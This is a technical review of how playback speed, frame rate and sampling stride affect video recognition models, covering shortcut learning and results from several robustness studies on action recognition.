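# Motion speed as a shortcut in video models, and what playback-speed augmentation changes

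## How a video model sees speed, and when speed is a shortcut

A video recognition model is a neural network that takes in a short run of frames and returns a label, such as the action a person performs, or whether the footage came from a camera or an AI generator. The model receives the frames in order but has no direct measure of the time between them. It detects motion mostly as displacement, such as the change in a hand's or ball's position from one frame to the next. The size of that displacement depends partly on the event and partly on how someone filmed, edited and sampled it. A runner shifts only a few pixels per frame in a slow-motion replay, but many in sped-up footage. If the training clips for one label run slower than those for another, a model can score well by using speed alone, then fail on footage where that pairing does not hold. Some researchers respond by training models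 on altered playback speeds so that their predictions stop depending on speed. Others train models to recognise playback speed, because the task seems to help them learn about motion.

### From footage to input

Frame rate is the number of frames per second of footage. The sampling stride is the step between the frames a model takes from the video (a stride of 2 takes every second frame), and the clip length is the number of frames it takes. Practitioners write these two settings as clip length × stride. *A Deeper Dive Into What Deep Spatiotemporal Networks Encode*, by Kowal, Siam and colleagues, compares action-recognition networks, most of which took 8 × 8 clips, while others took 32 × 2, 16 × 4 or 8 × 32. At 30 frames per second, the first three settings all span about 2.1 seconds, and 8 × 32 spans 8.5. Even when two clips span the same time, an object moves four times as far between frames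 at stride 8 as at stride 2, so the same motion looks faster in the stride-8 input.

The frames enter the network as a block of numbers with four dimensions: colour channel, frame, height and width. The block usually doesn't include how much time passes between frames.

Architectures differ in how they combine frames, and *A Comprehensive Study of Deep Video Action Recognition* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2020) traces their history. A 3D convolutional network, such as C3D or I3D, slides small filters across height, width and time together, so each filter responds to a pattern over a few neighbouring frames. Other networks run an image network on separate frames and pool the features, often by averaging. Transformers cut the frames into patches and compute how strongly each patch should influence the others, including those in other frames. A video-language model connects a video encoder to a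 large language model and answers questions about the footage in text.

Speed dependence is most obvious in 3D convolutional models. Ganesh, Hofesmann and colleagues (2018) point out in *T-RECS* that the filters in these models apply fixed weights at fixed intervals between frames. A filter that responds to an arm moving 8 pixels per step has no built-in way to respond to the same gesture at 16 pixels per step.

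### Apparent speed

Playback speed, r, is the factor by which footage runs faster or slower than the event it shows, so 2× means twice as fast. Neighbouring frames in a file with frame rate f are 1/f seconds apart on the screen, which makes them r/f seconds apart in the event. A model with stride s therefore steps through the event in jumps of s·r/f seconds. If something moves across the image at v pixels per second of the event, its displacement from one input frame to the next is

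d = v·s·r/f

This d is the apparent speed, the quantity available to a motion-sensitive network. A clip of L frames covers L·s·r/f seconds of the event, counting one sampling interval per frame.

Take an object moving at 120 pixels per second and a model that reads 16 frames:

| Footage | Stride | Apparent speed (pixels per step) | Event time covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 fps at 1× | 2 | 8 | 1.07 s |
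| 30 fps at 2× | 2 | 16 | 2.13 s |
| 15 fps at 1× | 2 | 16 | 2.13 s |
| 30 fps at 1× | 4 | 16 | 2.13 s |
| 240 fps recording played at 30 fps (1/8×) | 2 | 1 | 0.13 s |

Doubling the playback speed, halving the frame rate and doubling the stride all have the same effect on displacement, because the three quantities enter the formula only as the ratio s·r/f. Displacement alone therefore cannot distinguish them. *The Pulse of Motion* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the nominal frame rate in a file's metadata from the physical frame rate, which is the number of frames per second of real-world time, or f/r in this notation. The slow-motion file in the last row has a nominal rate of 30 and a physical rate of 240. Gao, Wu and colleagues argue that internet-scale video collections mix slow motion, ordinary footage and time-lapse, and that training pipelines treat all of it as if a frame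 step always covered the same amount of time.

Dataset builders could in principle correct for r, but they often do not know it. Wu, Luo and colleagues (2026) assembled a large slow-motion dataset in *Seeing Fast and Slow* and found that the playback-speed metadata on public slow-motion videos was often noisy or incomplete.

The term v also depends on much besides how fast anyone moves. *SpeedNet* (Benaim, Ephrat and colleagues, 2020) shows a person walking back and forth, first far from the camera and then close to it. The image motion grows as the person approaches, although they keep walking at a normal pace. The paper distinguishes this motion from speediness, which is whether something moves faster or slower than is natural for it. A large apparent speed could come from a sprint, a time-lapse, a nearby camera or a long stride.

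The formula assumes a fixed stride, but some pipelines sample a set number of frames evenly across the whole file, as Zhou, Chung and Russakovsky (2025) did in *Seeing Beyond the Scene* when they tested the video-language model InternVL3. If someone speeds up an entire file to 2×, the new file has half as many frames and the effective stride also halves, so the model receives almost the same pictures as before. This no longer holds when dataset builders trim clips to a fixed playing time. Kinetics-400, a standard action-recognition dataset, uses ten-second clips, and ten seconds of quarter-speed footage holds only 2.5 seconds of action.

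Slowing footage down requires in-between frames that may not exist. Ganesh and colleagues resample a video by taking frame number ⌊α·i⌋ at step i, where α is the resampling factor and the brackets mean rounding down. With α = 2, this takes every second frame. With α = 0.2, it takes each frame five times, so a moving object stands still for four steps and then jumps the full distance between two original frames. The average displacement agrees with the formula, but the motion stutters. For their prepared test sets, they blended neighbouring frames instead. A high-speed camera would have captured real intermediate positions. A network may well respond differently to each of these three kinds of slow motion.

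### Traces that separate a fast clip from a low frame rate

The 2× clip and the 15 fps clip in the table have identical displacements. Any other differences depend on how the 15 fps file was made. If an editor dropped every second frame of the 30 fps recording, the two clips contain exactly the same frames, and the files differ only in the frame rate written in the header.

Filming at 15 fps may leave a trace in motion blur, because a camera gathers light over an exposure window and anything that moves during that window smears. If the shutter stays open for half of each frame interval, the exposure lasts 1/60 of a second at 30 fps and the object in the example smears over 2 pixels. At 15 fps the exposure lasts 1/30 of a second and the smear is 4 pixels. The sped-up clip and the low-frame-rate clip then both show 16-pixel steps, but the smear is 2 pixels in the first and 4 in the second.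 If both are shot with a 1/60-second exposure, the difference disappears. Gao and colleagues reproduced this range of blur when they built training data from 240 fps video. For some clips they kept single frames, which adds no blur, and for others they averaged frames over a quarter, a half or the whole of the new frame interval. Real slow motion tends to be sharp because high-speed cameras use short exposures, so sharpness could become a sign of slow footage.

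Compression also leaves traces of a speed change. Hosler and Stamm (2020) observed in *Detecting Video Speed Manipulation* that editing software changes speed by periodically duplicating or deleting frames. At 1.25×, for instance, it removes one frame in five. Video encoders store the differences between frames, so a duplicate takes almost no bytes and a gap takes extra, and the sizes of the encoded frames dip or rise at regular intervals. Their experiments covered speeds from 0.6× to 1.4×. An exact 2× removes every other frame, which makes all the gaps equal, so this pattern should not appear. A recognition model receives decoded pixels, not byte counts, so it could exploit compression only through the faint artefacts left in the picture. Benaim and colleagues treated such artefacts as a hazard when they trained a network to detect sped-up video.

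In many cases, sound would show whether a recording was sped up or its frame rate was lowered, because only speeding up raises the pitch. But the recognition models described here take only frames.

### When speed is a shortcut

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define shortcuts as decision rules that perform well on standard benchmarks but do not transfer to harder conditions, such as real use. Their toy example is a network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons are in the other two corners. The network learns to classify by position, so it does well on new pictures with the same arrangement but no better than guessing once the shapes move elsewhere. An ordinary held-out split can expose overfitting, because an overfitted model fails on new examples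 of the same kind, but it cannot expose a shortcut that still works on those examples.

For a video model, a shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but not in the data the model will be used on. Whether speed is a shortcut depends on the labels and on where the clips came from.

Some action labels depend on speed. Zhu and colleagues give the example of walking, jogging and running, which look much alike and differ mainly in tempo, meaning how fast someone performs the action in the world. *Temporal Pyramid Network for Action Recognition* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2020) describes a network component designed around such differences. Other labels apply whatever the tempo. In an example from Ganesh and colleagues, an expert chef and a novice are both chopping an onion, even though the novice is slower.

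In other cases, speed correlates with the label only because of how the clips were collected. Wu and colleagues note that editors use slow motion to stress key moments. If a dataset draws one sport from highlight reels and another from continuous coverage, playback speed will separate the two, even though neither sport is slower. Recording devices with different frame rates can create the same kind of correlation. If frames are sampled at a fixed stride, the same movement appears 2.4 times as fast in a class from a 25 fps archive as in a class filmed at 60 fps. A detector of AI-generated video may also learn this shortcut when its real and generated clips differ in frame rate.

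The two kinds of cue are harder to separate in a trained model than in a description, because tempo reaches the network only through d. If a clip of a runner is played at half speed, the displacements resemble a jogger's. A human viewer still recognises a run from the long stride and the moment when both feet are off the ground. A network that separated running from jogging by displacement alone would have learned a real difference between them but would still mislabel the slow-motion clip. Whether that counts as a shortcut depends on whether the model will be given slow-motion clips.

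A model that relies on playback speed can score well on one test set and badly on another. Suppose a dataset has 500 clips of high jumps and 500 of long jumps. Of these, 450 high-jump clips and 50 long-jump clips are in slow motion, and the rest run at normal speed. A rule that labels slow clips as high jumps and all others as long jumps gets 900 of the 1,000 right without using any information about the athlete's movement. It also scores 90% on a held-out set from the same source. If the pairing is reversed, so that 90% of the long jumps and 10% of the high jumps are slow, the rule scores 10%. A rule based on the athlete's movement would score about the same on both tests.

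Reversing the speeds is more informative than balancing them. If half of each class were in slow motion, the speed rule would score 50%, the same as random guessing. A model can score 10%, far below chance, only by consistently following the wrong cue.

Real models will usually fall between the two rules. If a model decides by speed on a share q of clips and reaches accuracy a on the others, it scores 0.9q + a(1 − q) with the original pairing and 0.1q + a(1 − q) with the reversed one. The difference is 0.8q, so a fall from 92% to 68% would put q at 30%. This estimate holds only if a is the same in both tests. That is a strong assumption, because slow long jumps were rare in training and the model may handle them badly for reasons unrelated to the shortcut.

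### Static appearance, the better-documented shortcut

Much more evidence exists for a different shortcut, the static content of the picture. For example, a model could label a clip as a golf swing because one frame shows a golf course. Kowal and colleagues call information static if a single frame is enough to establish it, as with colour and texture, and dynamic if it takes several frames.

Zhou and colleagues measured the effect with videos that paste a person performing one action onto the background of another. The models chose among five labels: the person's action, the action that belongs to the background, and three unrelated actions. Slow-Only, a 3D convolutional network, chose the background's action in 55.41% of videos and the person's in 35.81%. InternVL3-78B, the largest video-language model tested, chose the background's in 48.39% and the person's in 45.73%. InternVL3 chose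 the person's action more often when given more frames. Editing artefacts may account for some of the errors, but they don't obviously explain why the models would favour the background's action over the three unrelated ones.

Shortcuts can work well on video benchmarks. In *Unbiasing through Textual Descriptions*, Shvetsova, Nagrani and colleagues (2025) used AI models to list the objects visible in video frames, then measured how many test clips a classifier could label from the lists alone. It could label 73% of clips in the action dataset UCF101 and 55% in Kinetics-400, but only 7% in Something-Something v2, which shows simple manipulations of everyday objects. They also separate associations that make sense anywhere (a piano suggests playing the piano) from accidents of one dataset (flowers in the background suggest applying make-up). Tempo is more like the first kind of association,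 and playback speed is more like the second.

Video models do not always prefer static cues. *Probing Identity-Specific Motion Signatures* (Lei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that models identifying basketball players from free throws relied on jerseys and faces. When the team trained the same kind of model to tell free throws from three-pointers, where jerseys don't help, maps of the image regions behind its decisions followed the arms and torso through the shot. A model is likely to use speed, too, mainly when static cues do not already give the answer.

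This complicates any test of speed. If a network averages per-frame features, playing a basketball clip at 2× changes which frames it receives, but nearly all of them still show a court, a hoop and a ball, so the average hardly changes. The extreme case is a clip that repeats a single frame. Li, Liu and colleagues built such test clips in *Mitigating and Evaluating Static Bias of Action Representations*, replacing the original background, to measure how much a model can infer from the person's appearance alone. In these clips v is zero, so d is zero at every playback speed. A model that classifies real clips the way it classifies frozen ones is not using d, and doubling d will not change its answer. Some sensitivity to speed can remain, since a clip that covers twice as much time may include a new pose or a scene cut, and a single frame can show blur.

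A model whose accuracy stays steady across playback speeds may therefore recognise the movement at any speed, or it may not use movement at all. Testing it on frozen clips, which repeat a single frame, helps to tell which and needs no retraining. If accuracy holds at 2× and barely drops on frozen clips, the model was probably relying on the scene. If accuracy holds at 2× but falls sharply on frozen clips, there is much stronger evidence that the model tolerates changes in speed. *ALBAR* (Fioresi, Dave and Shah, 2025) also uses frozen clips in training, penalising a network for naming the correct action from them.

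## How accuracy changes when footage is sped up or slowed down

To test whether a model depends on speed, researchers usually train it on ordinary footage and then change the speed of the evaluation clips. They may change the playback speed, delete frames to lower the frame rate, or widen the gap between the frames the model samples. Any of these can raise the apparent speed, but many models first resample every clip to a fixed number of frames, which cancels much of the change. This partly explains why reported accuracy losses range from almost nothing to more than 50 percentage points.

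### Four classifiers at fifteen speeds

Ganesh and colleagues ran an early sweep of playback speeds in 2018. They trained four action classifiers at normal speed on HMDB51, which has 51 actions taken from films and web videos, and UCF101, which has 101 actions. They then tested the classifiers on clips played at 0.2× to 3× speed, in steps of 0.2, keeping the number of input frames the same.

Two of the classifiers, C3D and I3D, are 3D convolutional networks, while the other two extract features from each frame separately. TSN (temporal segment network) divides a video into three segments, takes a snippet from each and pools the results. ConvNet+LSTM passes its frame features to a recurrent network, which retains information from earlier frames.

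| Model | HMDB51 accuracy at 1× | HMDB51 spread | UCF101 accuracy at 1× | UCF101 spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I3D | 60.92% | 3.55 | 88.95% | 6.00 |
| C3D | 49.41% | 3.11 | 78.35% | 2.67 |
| TSN | 44.12% | 0.79 | 77.40% | 1.02 |
| ConvNet+LSTM | 45.36% | 0.64 | 78.91% | 0.62 |

The spread is the standard deviation of accuracy over the 15 speeds, in percentage points. It is smaller than the gap between the best and worst accuracy, which for 15 values must be between about 2 and 5.5 times the standard deviation. I3D's accuracy on UCF101 therefore varied by at least 12 points or so, and perhaps by as much as 33. ConvNet+LSTM's accuracy varied by at most about 3.5 points on either dataset.

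Ganesh and colleagues attribute the contrast to architecture. That is plausible, but the networks also differed in their earlier training. C3D and I3D started from networks trained on video, and the other two from networks trained on still images. A model whose accuracy varies little with speed also isn't necessarily the better choice. Averaged over all the speeds, I3D got 58.2% of HMDB51 clips right, against 45.3% for ConvNet+LSTM and 43.1% for TSN.

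Slowing a clip by resampling repeats frames, so at 0.2× C3D's 16 input frames contain only about four different pictures, which is close to the frozen-clip test. The accuracy of C3D and I3D dropped sharply at the extremes of the range, which Ganesh and colleagues attribute to the repeated frames. Some of the loss at the slow end probably comes from missing movement rather than slow movement. TSN and ConvNet+LSTM lost little accuracy even there, which suggests that they relied mostly on individual frames.

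In the table, I3D was less stable on UCF101 than on HMDB51. This is harder to reconcile with the idea that static cues protect a network from changes of speed, because those cues should have helped on UCF101, where a list of the objects in view is enough to label most clips. Either I3D did not rely on those cues, or the stuttering and skipping disturbed its features so much that it could no longer use them. In both cases, a network trained on a dataset that can be solved from still images will not necessarily tolerate a change of speed.

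### How far single actions swing

Overall accuracy can hide large changes in opposite directions, so Ganesh and colleagues also report the difference between the highest and lowest accuracy for each HMDB51 action as speed varies. For "jump" in I3D, the difference was 50 points, which they cut to 6.7 by retraining on altered speeds. C3D's accuracy on "flic_flac", a backward handspring, also varied by 50 points. I3D's accuracy varied by 46.7 points on both "chew" and "kick_ball", and by 43.3 on "hug". But I3D classified every sit-up clip correctly at every speed, and its accuracy on "ride_bike" varied by only 3.3 points. A bicycle is visible in almost any frame of a cycling clip, so static cues may well explain the small change for "ride_bike".

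The 50-point swing for "jump" is worth checking because it rests on very few clips. Every reported swing is a multiple of 3.33 points, or one clip in 30, so 50 points is a net change of 15 clips.

The swings most likely compare the best single speed with the worst of the 15. The table captions describe them as differences between four bands of speed, such as 0.2× to 0.6×, but a band that pooled three speeds would contain 90 trials per action, and the swings would then come in steps of 1.1 points. The average accuracies in the same tables fit 450 trials, or 30 clips at 15 speeds (2.89%, for example, is 13 out of 450).

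Taking the best and worst of fifteen noisy measurements exaggerates the difference between them. Suppose I3D's chance of recognising a jump were 42.4% at every speed, its average for that action, and each trial were independent. With 30 clips at each speed, the standard error would be about 9 points, and the expected gap between the best and worst speeds would be about 31 points, even though speed had no effect. The real noise must be much smaller, because the same 30 clips are used at every speed and an easy clip tends to stay easy. So speed probably did affect "jump". But 50 points is the largest gap among 51 actions and four models, so a new set of clips would probably give a smaller one.

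The averages over all actions are safer to rely on. The mean swing was 21.5 points for I3D and 17.5 for C3D, against 8.7 for TSN and 8.6 for ConvNet+LSTM. The same best-minus-worst calculation was applied to all four models on the same clips, so it exaggerates the swing for each of them. TSN and ConvNet+LSTM give a rough idea of how large a swing the calculation produces when overall accuracy barely changes. The swings for I3D and C3D, the 3D convolutional networks, were about twice as large or more.

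The changes in accuracy do not follow a simple rule. Speeding clips up made ConvNet+LSTM better at recognising hugging but worse at recognising sword fights. For TSN, slow clips gave the worst results on "sword" and the best on "sit". This makes it hard to tell whether speed was acting as a shortcut. If it was, the models should more often mistake sped-up clips for actions whose training clips looked fast. Checking this requires knowing which wrong labels the models chose, which accuracy does not show. The sweep does show that I3D and C3D depended on speed in some way.

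### Datasets that need motion

How much accuracy a model can lose depends partly on how much the dataset requires it to use motion. In *Keeping Your Eye on the Ball*, Patrick, Campbell and colleagues (2021) trained one transformer on single frames and another on several. On Kinetics-400, the single-frame model reached 73.2% accuracy and the multi-frame model 79.7%. On Something-Something V2, the figures were 27.1% and 66.5%. A model that lost all use of motion but kept everything else would therefore lose about 6.5 points on Kinetics-400 and 39 on Something-Something V2.

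The same paper includes a test of apparent speed. Patrick and colleagues lengthened the sampling stride while keeping the number of frames constant, and compared three kinds of attention, the step in which a transformer weighs patches against one another:

- Joint attention compares each patch with every patch in every frame at once.
- Divided attention alternates between patches in the same frame and patches at the same position in other frames.
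- Trajectory attention, their own proposal, looks in each frame separately for the place where the content of a patch has probably moved, gathers information there, and then combines it along the path.

If a ball crosses half the picture between two frames, the patch it left shows grass in the second frame. Divided attention still directly links that patch across the two frames, whereas trajectory attention can follow the ball. Patrick and colleagues therefore predicted that their method's advantage would grow with the stride, and it did, most clearly on Something-Something V2. At the ordinary stride, trajectory attention scored 66.5% on that dataset, against 64.2% for divided attention and 64.0% for joint attention. On Kinetics-400, all three were within 1.2 points of one another.

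The comparison between the three methods is fair because they all receive the same frames at any given stride. It is much less useful for judging how speed affects a single model. Because the number of frames is constant, a longer stride also covers more of the clip, and the longest covers all of it. Patrick and colleagues do not state whether they retrained the models for each stride. If they did, the test measures how well each design learns from widely spaced frames, rather than how well it handles a speed it wasn't trained on.

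In *Benchmarking the Robustness of Spatial-Temporal Models Against Corruptions*, Yi, Yang and colleagues (2021) found a similar contrast between Kinetics and Something-Something V2 when they lowered the frame rate. Their benchmark applies twelve kinds of damage to test videos, including fog, compression, lost data packets and frame-rate conversion, at five levels of severity each. They trained eight networks on undamaged clips from reduced versions of the datasets, with 200 classes from Kinetics and 87 from Something-Something V2.

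On the Kinetics clips, frame-rate conversion reduced accuracy the least of the twelve changes tested, for every network. The loss was between 0.7 and 1.9 points, based on the paper's results table (its text gives 1.1 to 1.6). On Something-Something V2, the seven convolutional networks lost between 9.5 and 11.9 points. TimeSformer, the only transformer, lost 3.4, though it also had nearly three times as many parameters as the largest convolutional network.

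The greater loss on Something-Something is doubtful evidence that those models depended on speed, because of how the frames were sampled. Yi and colleagues took 32 frames spread evenly over each clip, so a lower frame rate leaves the apparent speed about the same as long as the clip has enough frames. A Something-Something clip lasts 3 to 5 seconds and needs 6.4 to 10.7 frames per second to supply 32 different frames, while a Kinetics clip lasts 6 to 10 seconds and needs only 3.2 to 5.3. At the more severe levels, the shorter clips may have run out of frames, and the network would have received repeats. The greater loss could therefore come from shorter clips, a greater need for motion, or both.

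Yi and colleagues also trained one network, a 3D ResNet-18, on frame-rate-converted clips from 40 Kinetics classes. Conversion had lowered this network's accuracy by only 2.1 points, so the training had little room to help, and accuracy on converted clips rose only from 76.8% to 77.2%.

### The same poses at a different pace

A more recent study, *SHARDeg* (Malzard, Mital and colleagues, 2025), comes closer to separating a change of pace from a loss of information. It uses skeleton data, in which each frame contains only the 3D positions of 25 body joints, so a model cannot use background scenery, clothing or motion blur to identify the action. The dataset, NTU RGB+D 120, contains 114,480 clips of 120 actions recorded at 30 frames per second.

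They trained five networks at the full frame rate and then lowered the rate of the test clips by keeping every second, third, sixth or tenth frame. They note that security cameras typically record at similarly low rates, 5 to 15 frames per second. In a second round, they filled in the missing frames by interpolation, placing each joint on a straight line between its positions in the nearest remaining frames.

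These are the accuracies of three of the networks when Malzard and colleagues tested them on camera set-ups that the training data did not include:

| Frame rate of test clips | MS-G3D | DeGCN | LogSigRNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 fps | 84.2% | 89.1% | 77.1% |
| 15 fps | 57.3% | 81.7% | 74.9% |
| 10 fps | 31.3% | 72.5% | 64.6% |
| 10 fps, gaps filled | 71.9% | 73.4% | 75.8% |
| 3 fps | 6.9% | 47.9% | 19.2% |
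| 3 fps, gaps filled | 50.4% | 51.9% | 63.3% |

At 10 frames per second, MS-G3D lost 52.9 points and DeGCN only 16.6, although both received the same skeletons. The difference probably lies in how each network prepares its input. Keeping every third frame of a three-second clip reduces it from 90 frames to 30. MS-G3D always fills 300 slots by repeating short clips, so it now repeats those 30 frames ten times, and the action runs three times as fast in each repetition. DeGCN resizes each clip to 64 frames by interpolation, so the action runs at about the same speed whether the clip had 90 frames or 30.

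Filling the gaps restores the shortened clip to 90 frames and its original pace, and MS-G3D's accuracy recovers to 71.9%. DeGCN, whose input had hardly changed pace, gains less than a percentage point. On the dataset's other standard test, which uses people not seen in training, MS-G3D's accuracy falls to 36.6% at 10 frames per second and recovers to 68.6% when the gaps are filled.

This recovery is strong evidence that speed affects accuracy, because interpolation computes every new skeleton from the surviving ones and restores nothing from the deleted frames. The input already contained the information needed to get 71.9% right, but MS-G3D could not use it at triple speed. Restoring the original speed recovered 40.6 of the 52.9 points it had lost. The other 12.3 points are a reasonable estimate of the loss due to the deleted poses, and they are not far from DeGCN's total loss. This split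 is approximate, since interpolation also smooths the movement and reduces the number of repetitions.

Malzard and colleagues also deleted frames in one continuous block, which removes part of the action but leaves most of the remaining movement at its normal pace. Deleting two thirds of the frames this way lowered MS-G3D's accuracy to 31.2%, almost the same as keeping every third frame, which triples the pace of the action. DeGCN scored 72.5% with every third frame but only 30.5% with the block removed. Interpolation barely helped MS-G3D after a block deletion (31.9%), which is consistent with missing content being the problem.

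LogSigRNN summarises the path of each joint by its signature, a set of integrals that depend on the shape of the path and the order of its points but not on how fast the joint travels along it. Its accuracy fell by only about two points at 15 frames per second, but dropped to 19.2% at 3 frames per second. Interpolation raised that to 63.3%, the best result of the five networks.

If the whole network were speed-invariant, restoring the pace should not have mattered so much. It probably did because LogSigRNN computes its signatures over short windows of time and fills the unused part of its 300 slots by repeating the last frame. Although the signature of a given stretch of motion does not depend on speed, a shortened clip occupies fewer windows, and each window covers more of the action.

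### A label that a single pose can settle

*Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Recognition of Sign Language Handshapes* (Granero-Moya, del Corral Farrarós and colleagues, 2026) found almost no effect from similar changes in frame rate. The team trained three kinds of network on American Sign Language and tested them on Catalan Sign Language. The training videos, from webcams and phones, mostly ran at about 30 frames per second, while the test videos, from a studio, ran at 50. To bring the frame rates closer, the team kept every second or third frame of the test clips, which gave 25 and 16.7 frames per second.

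On average, accuracy rose by no more than 0.7 points. Cropping the test videos to resemble a webcam or phone picture raised it by 10.5 to 11.3 points. Granero-Moya and colleagues conclude that framing, not frame rate, was the main obstacle.

This test covered a narrower range of speeds than the skeleton study. If people sign at about the same pace in both languages, a hand moves 0.6 times as far per frame in the 50 fps clips as in the training data, 1.2 times as far at 25 fps, and 1.8 times as far at 16.7 fps. MS-G3D lost 27 points at a factor of 2, so a network with the same sensitivity should still have shown some loss at 1.8.

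The task explains most of the difference. A handshape depends on which fingers the signer extends, how far the fingers bend, whether they are spread and where the thumb is, so one clear frame can be enough to identify it. One of the three networks receives only one frame, taken when the hand moves least, so a lower frame rate can affect it only by changing which frame that is. Averaging its results with those of the other two networks makes the overall effect of frame rate look smaller.

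SL-GCN is the network most comparable to those in the skeleton study because it also processes the body's joints over time. Its handshape accuracy rose by 2.7 points at 25 frames per second and by 2.4 at 16.7, averaged over the different croppings and both training sets. That could be a small benefit from moving closer to the training speed, although 16.7 is proportionally about as far from 30 as 50 is. It could just as easily be noise, since the test set has only 74 clips, all from one signer, and each clip accounts for 1.35 points. Labels such as the path of a movement or the number of repetitions would depend much more on timing, but the Catalan clips had labels only for handshape.

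## Why accuracy falls at an unfamiliar speed

A model can lose accuracy on 2× footage even if it doesn't use speed to choose a label. Changing the playback speed also changes how much of the action a clip contains, which moments fall between its frames, how repeated movements look, and what range of values the network's layers receive. Any of these changes can cause errors. To show that a model relies on speed, researchers have to rule out these other causes or find a pattern of errors that only reliance on speed would produce.

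### What the frames leave out

At normal speed, 16 frames sampled at a stride of 2 from a 30 fps file cover 1.07 seconds of a high jump. At half speed, they cover only 0.53 seconds, which might include only the run-up, and that looks much like the run-up to a long jump. At 2×, the clip might include the whole jump and then a cut to the crowd. A person could also misidentify the action in these clips.

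Faster playback also widens the gaps between frames, so a brief moment can fall between two of them. If the moment lasts m seconds and the frames are g seconds of event time apart, the chance that at least one frame shows it is m/g, or 1 if m is larger than g. For a moment that lasts 0.3 seconds, that chance is 30% at one frame per second of the event and 100% at five.

*Moment-Video* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested video-language models with 1,000 questions about such moments. In a sample of 300 questions, 87.7% of the decisive events lasted a second or less. Gemini-3.1-Pro answered 26.9% of the full set correctly at one frame per second and 38.3% at five, while Qwen3.5-27B improved only from 24.1% to 25.7%, even at 16 frames per second. Two annotators judged whether the frames each open-weight model received at 8 frames per second were enough to answer the 300 sampled questions.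 The frames were sufficient for 278 to 291 questions, depending on the model, but the models answered only 21.2% to 31.6% of those correctly. Skipped moments therefore explain some errors, but most have another cause.

Huang, Ramanathan and colleagues (2018), in *What Makes a Video a Video*, tried to separate the loss of motion from such side effects. When they gave C3D one frame repeated 16 times, its accuracy on UCF101 clips fell from 79% to 54%. Without retraining C3D, they then tried several frames, kept the one that gave the most confident prediction, and used a second network to generate a moving clip from it. This network had learned to reproduce C3D's internal features for real clips, but it received no information about how anything in the test clip had moved. These changes reduced the accuracy loss from 25 percentage points to 6 on UCF101 and from 15 to 5 on Kinetics.

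Most of the original loss therefore came from a badly chosen frame and an unfamiliar kind of input. But the generator could produce a typical movement from the picture, such as a swing for a golfer, so the remaining 6 points measure only what the real motion added beyond that. C3D may therefore depend on motion for more than 6 points of its accuracy.

### Aliased and artificial motion

When the frames are too far apart, a fast repeated movement can look slow, still or reversed. This effect is called aliasing. To avoid it, a model needs more than two frames per cycle of the movement, a threshold known as the Nyquist limit. Suppose a wheel with one marked spoke turns nine times per second, and a model takes every frame of a 30 fps file:

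| Playback speed | Event time between frames | Real turn between frames | Apparent turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 1/30 s | 108° forwards | 108° forwards |
| 2× | 1/15 s | 216° forwards | 144° backwards |
| 3× | 1/10 s | 324° forwards | 36° backwards |

At 3×, the wheel appears to turn backwards at a third of its original speed, instead of forwards at three times that speed.

People move more slowly than wheels, but many models also sample more sparsely. A network that takes 8 frames at a stride of 8 from 30 fps footage receives 3.75 frames per second. Someone clapping four times per second would seem to clap once every four seconds, in a clip that lasts only about two seconds. The gaps between frames are much wider in video-language models that spread a fixed number of frames over a long video, a case that *EchoPrune* (2026) discusses. Thirty-two frames spread evenly over a ten-minute video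 are almost 19 seconds apart.

Interpolation cannot repair aliasing, as *Across Scales & Across Dimensions* (2020) points out. If the sampled frames show a wheel turning backwards, interpolation only makes the backward motion smoother. *Low Pass Filter for Anti-aliasing in Temporal Action Localization* (2021) found that sparse sampling in time usually caused aliasing errors in systems that locate when an action starts and ends. The tests of action classifiers at different playback speeds did not measure how much aliasing lowers accuracy.

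The repeated or blended frames in slowed footage can also cause errors. Repeated frames can create a pause, and blending can leave two faint copies of a moving arm. A model can react to either without using the distance the arm has moved. *DynaCue* (2026), a statistical test for differences between two groups of videos, counts frozen frames separately because its main measure of motion does not directly record pauses.

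### Normalisation and Frame Flexible Network

Even when the frames contain everything a model needs, its layers may be fitted to a different speed. Many networks use batch normalisation, which rescales each internal feature. For a feature value x, the layer computes

y = γ(x − μ)/√(σ² + ε) + β

Here μ and σ² are the feature's mean and variance in the training data, γ and β are the learned scale and shift, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. At test time, the layer normally still uses the μ and σ² from training. Suppose a feature that responds to movement has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1 on the training clips. If faster clips raise its mean to 5, the rescaled values centre on 3 instead of 0 before γ and β are applied, and later layers receive values that were rare in training.

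Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2023) proposed in *Frame Flexible Network* that this mismatch is a major reason why models fail at unfamiliar frame counts. They trained models on 16 frames spread evenly over each video, then tested them on 4 or 8 frames spread the same way. A video's clips all cover the same event, but with 4 frames everything moves about four times as far between frames as it does with 16. They also trained a separate model at each frame count to measure how much having fewer frames lowers accuracy when the count is familiar.

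Most of the detailed results are for TSM, an image network that passes some features between neighbouring frames, on Something-Something V1. The lower rows of the table show Frame Flexible Network (FFN), the team's remedy, with and without its parts:

| TSM model | 4 frames | 8 frames | 16 frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained at 16 frames only | 20.60% | 37.36% | 48.55% |
| Trained separately at each count | 39.71% | 45.63% | 48.55% |
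| Trained at 16, then fine-tuned at 4 | 39.95% | 40.37% | 28.96% |
| FFN | 42.85% | 48.20% | 50.79% |
| FFN with shared normalisation | 35.79% | 46.80% | 44.62% |
| FFN without distillation | 39.61% | 45.65% | 48.07% |
| FFN with separate convolutions | 41.51% | 47.16% | 48.23% |
| FFN without the extra layers | 41.91% | 47.92% | 49.84% |

The 16-frame model loses 27.95 points when tested with 4 frames. A model trained and tested with 4 frames scores only 8.84 points below the 16-frame model tested with 16, so the other 19.11 points come from testing the model with a different number of frames than it was trained on. Conversely, the fine-tuned model does worse with 16 frames than with 4, even though 16 frames contain more information.

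The gap between the 16-frame model and the separately trained ones shrinks from 8.27 points at 8 frames to 1.74 at 12 and 0.52 at 14. Zhang and colleagues take this as support for their explanation, because similar frame counts should produce similar feature statistics. But reliance on speed would produce the same pattern, since things move only slightly further between frames at 14 frames than at 16.

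More direct evidence is that the means and variances in a TSM trained at 4 frames differed visibly from those in one trained at 16. Two separately trained networks might differ anyway because they learn different features, but frame count is the more likely cause here, since the statistics of an ordinary 16-frame TSM closely matched those of an FFN running at 16 frames.

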